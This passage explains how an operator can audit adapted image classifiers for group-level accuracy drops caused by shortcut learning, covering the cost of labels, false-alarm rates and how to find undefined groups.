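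The operator can check for harm with less effort by testing every adapted model on the same stored set of labelled images from each group. A fall in one group's accuracy would suggest that the updates have strengthened a shortcut. But stored images of clear scenes may not reveal a problem that appears only in fog. The set may also be small. If it contained 56 waterbirds on land, as the Waterbirds training set does, the margin of error in the example would be about 11 points.

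Checking four groups separately with 100 labels each takes 400 labels per audit, and the operator must repeat the audit as the stream changes. If each of the four tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%, so the operator needs stricter tests or more labels. An audit also covers only the groups that someone has defined. Labelling a random sample of all the images on which the models disagree could help the operator find other groups, because a cluster of broken answers with the same background or colour would point to a shortcut that nobody had listed.
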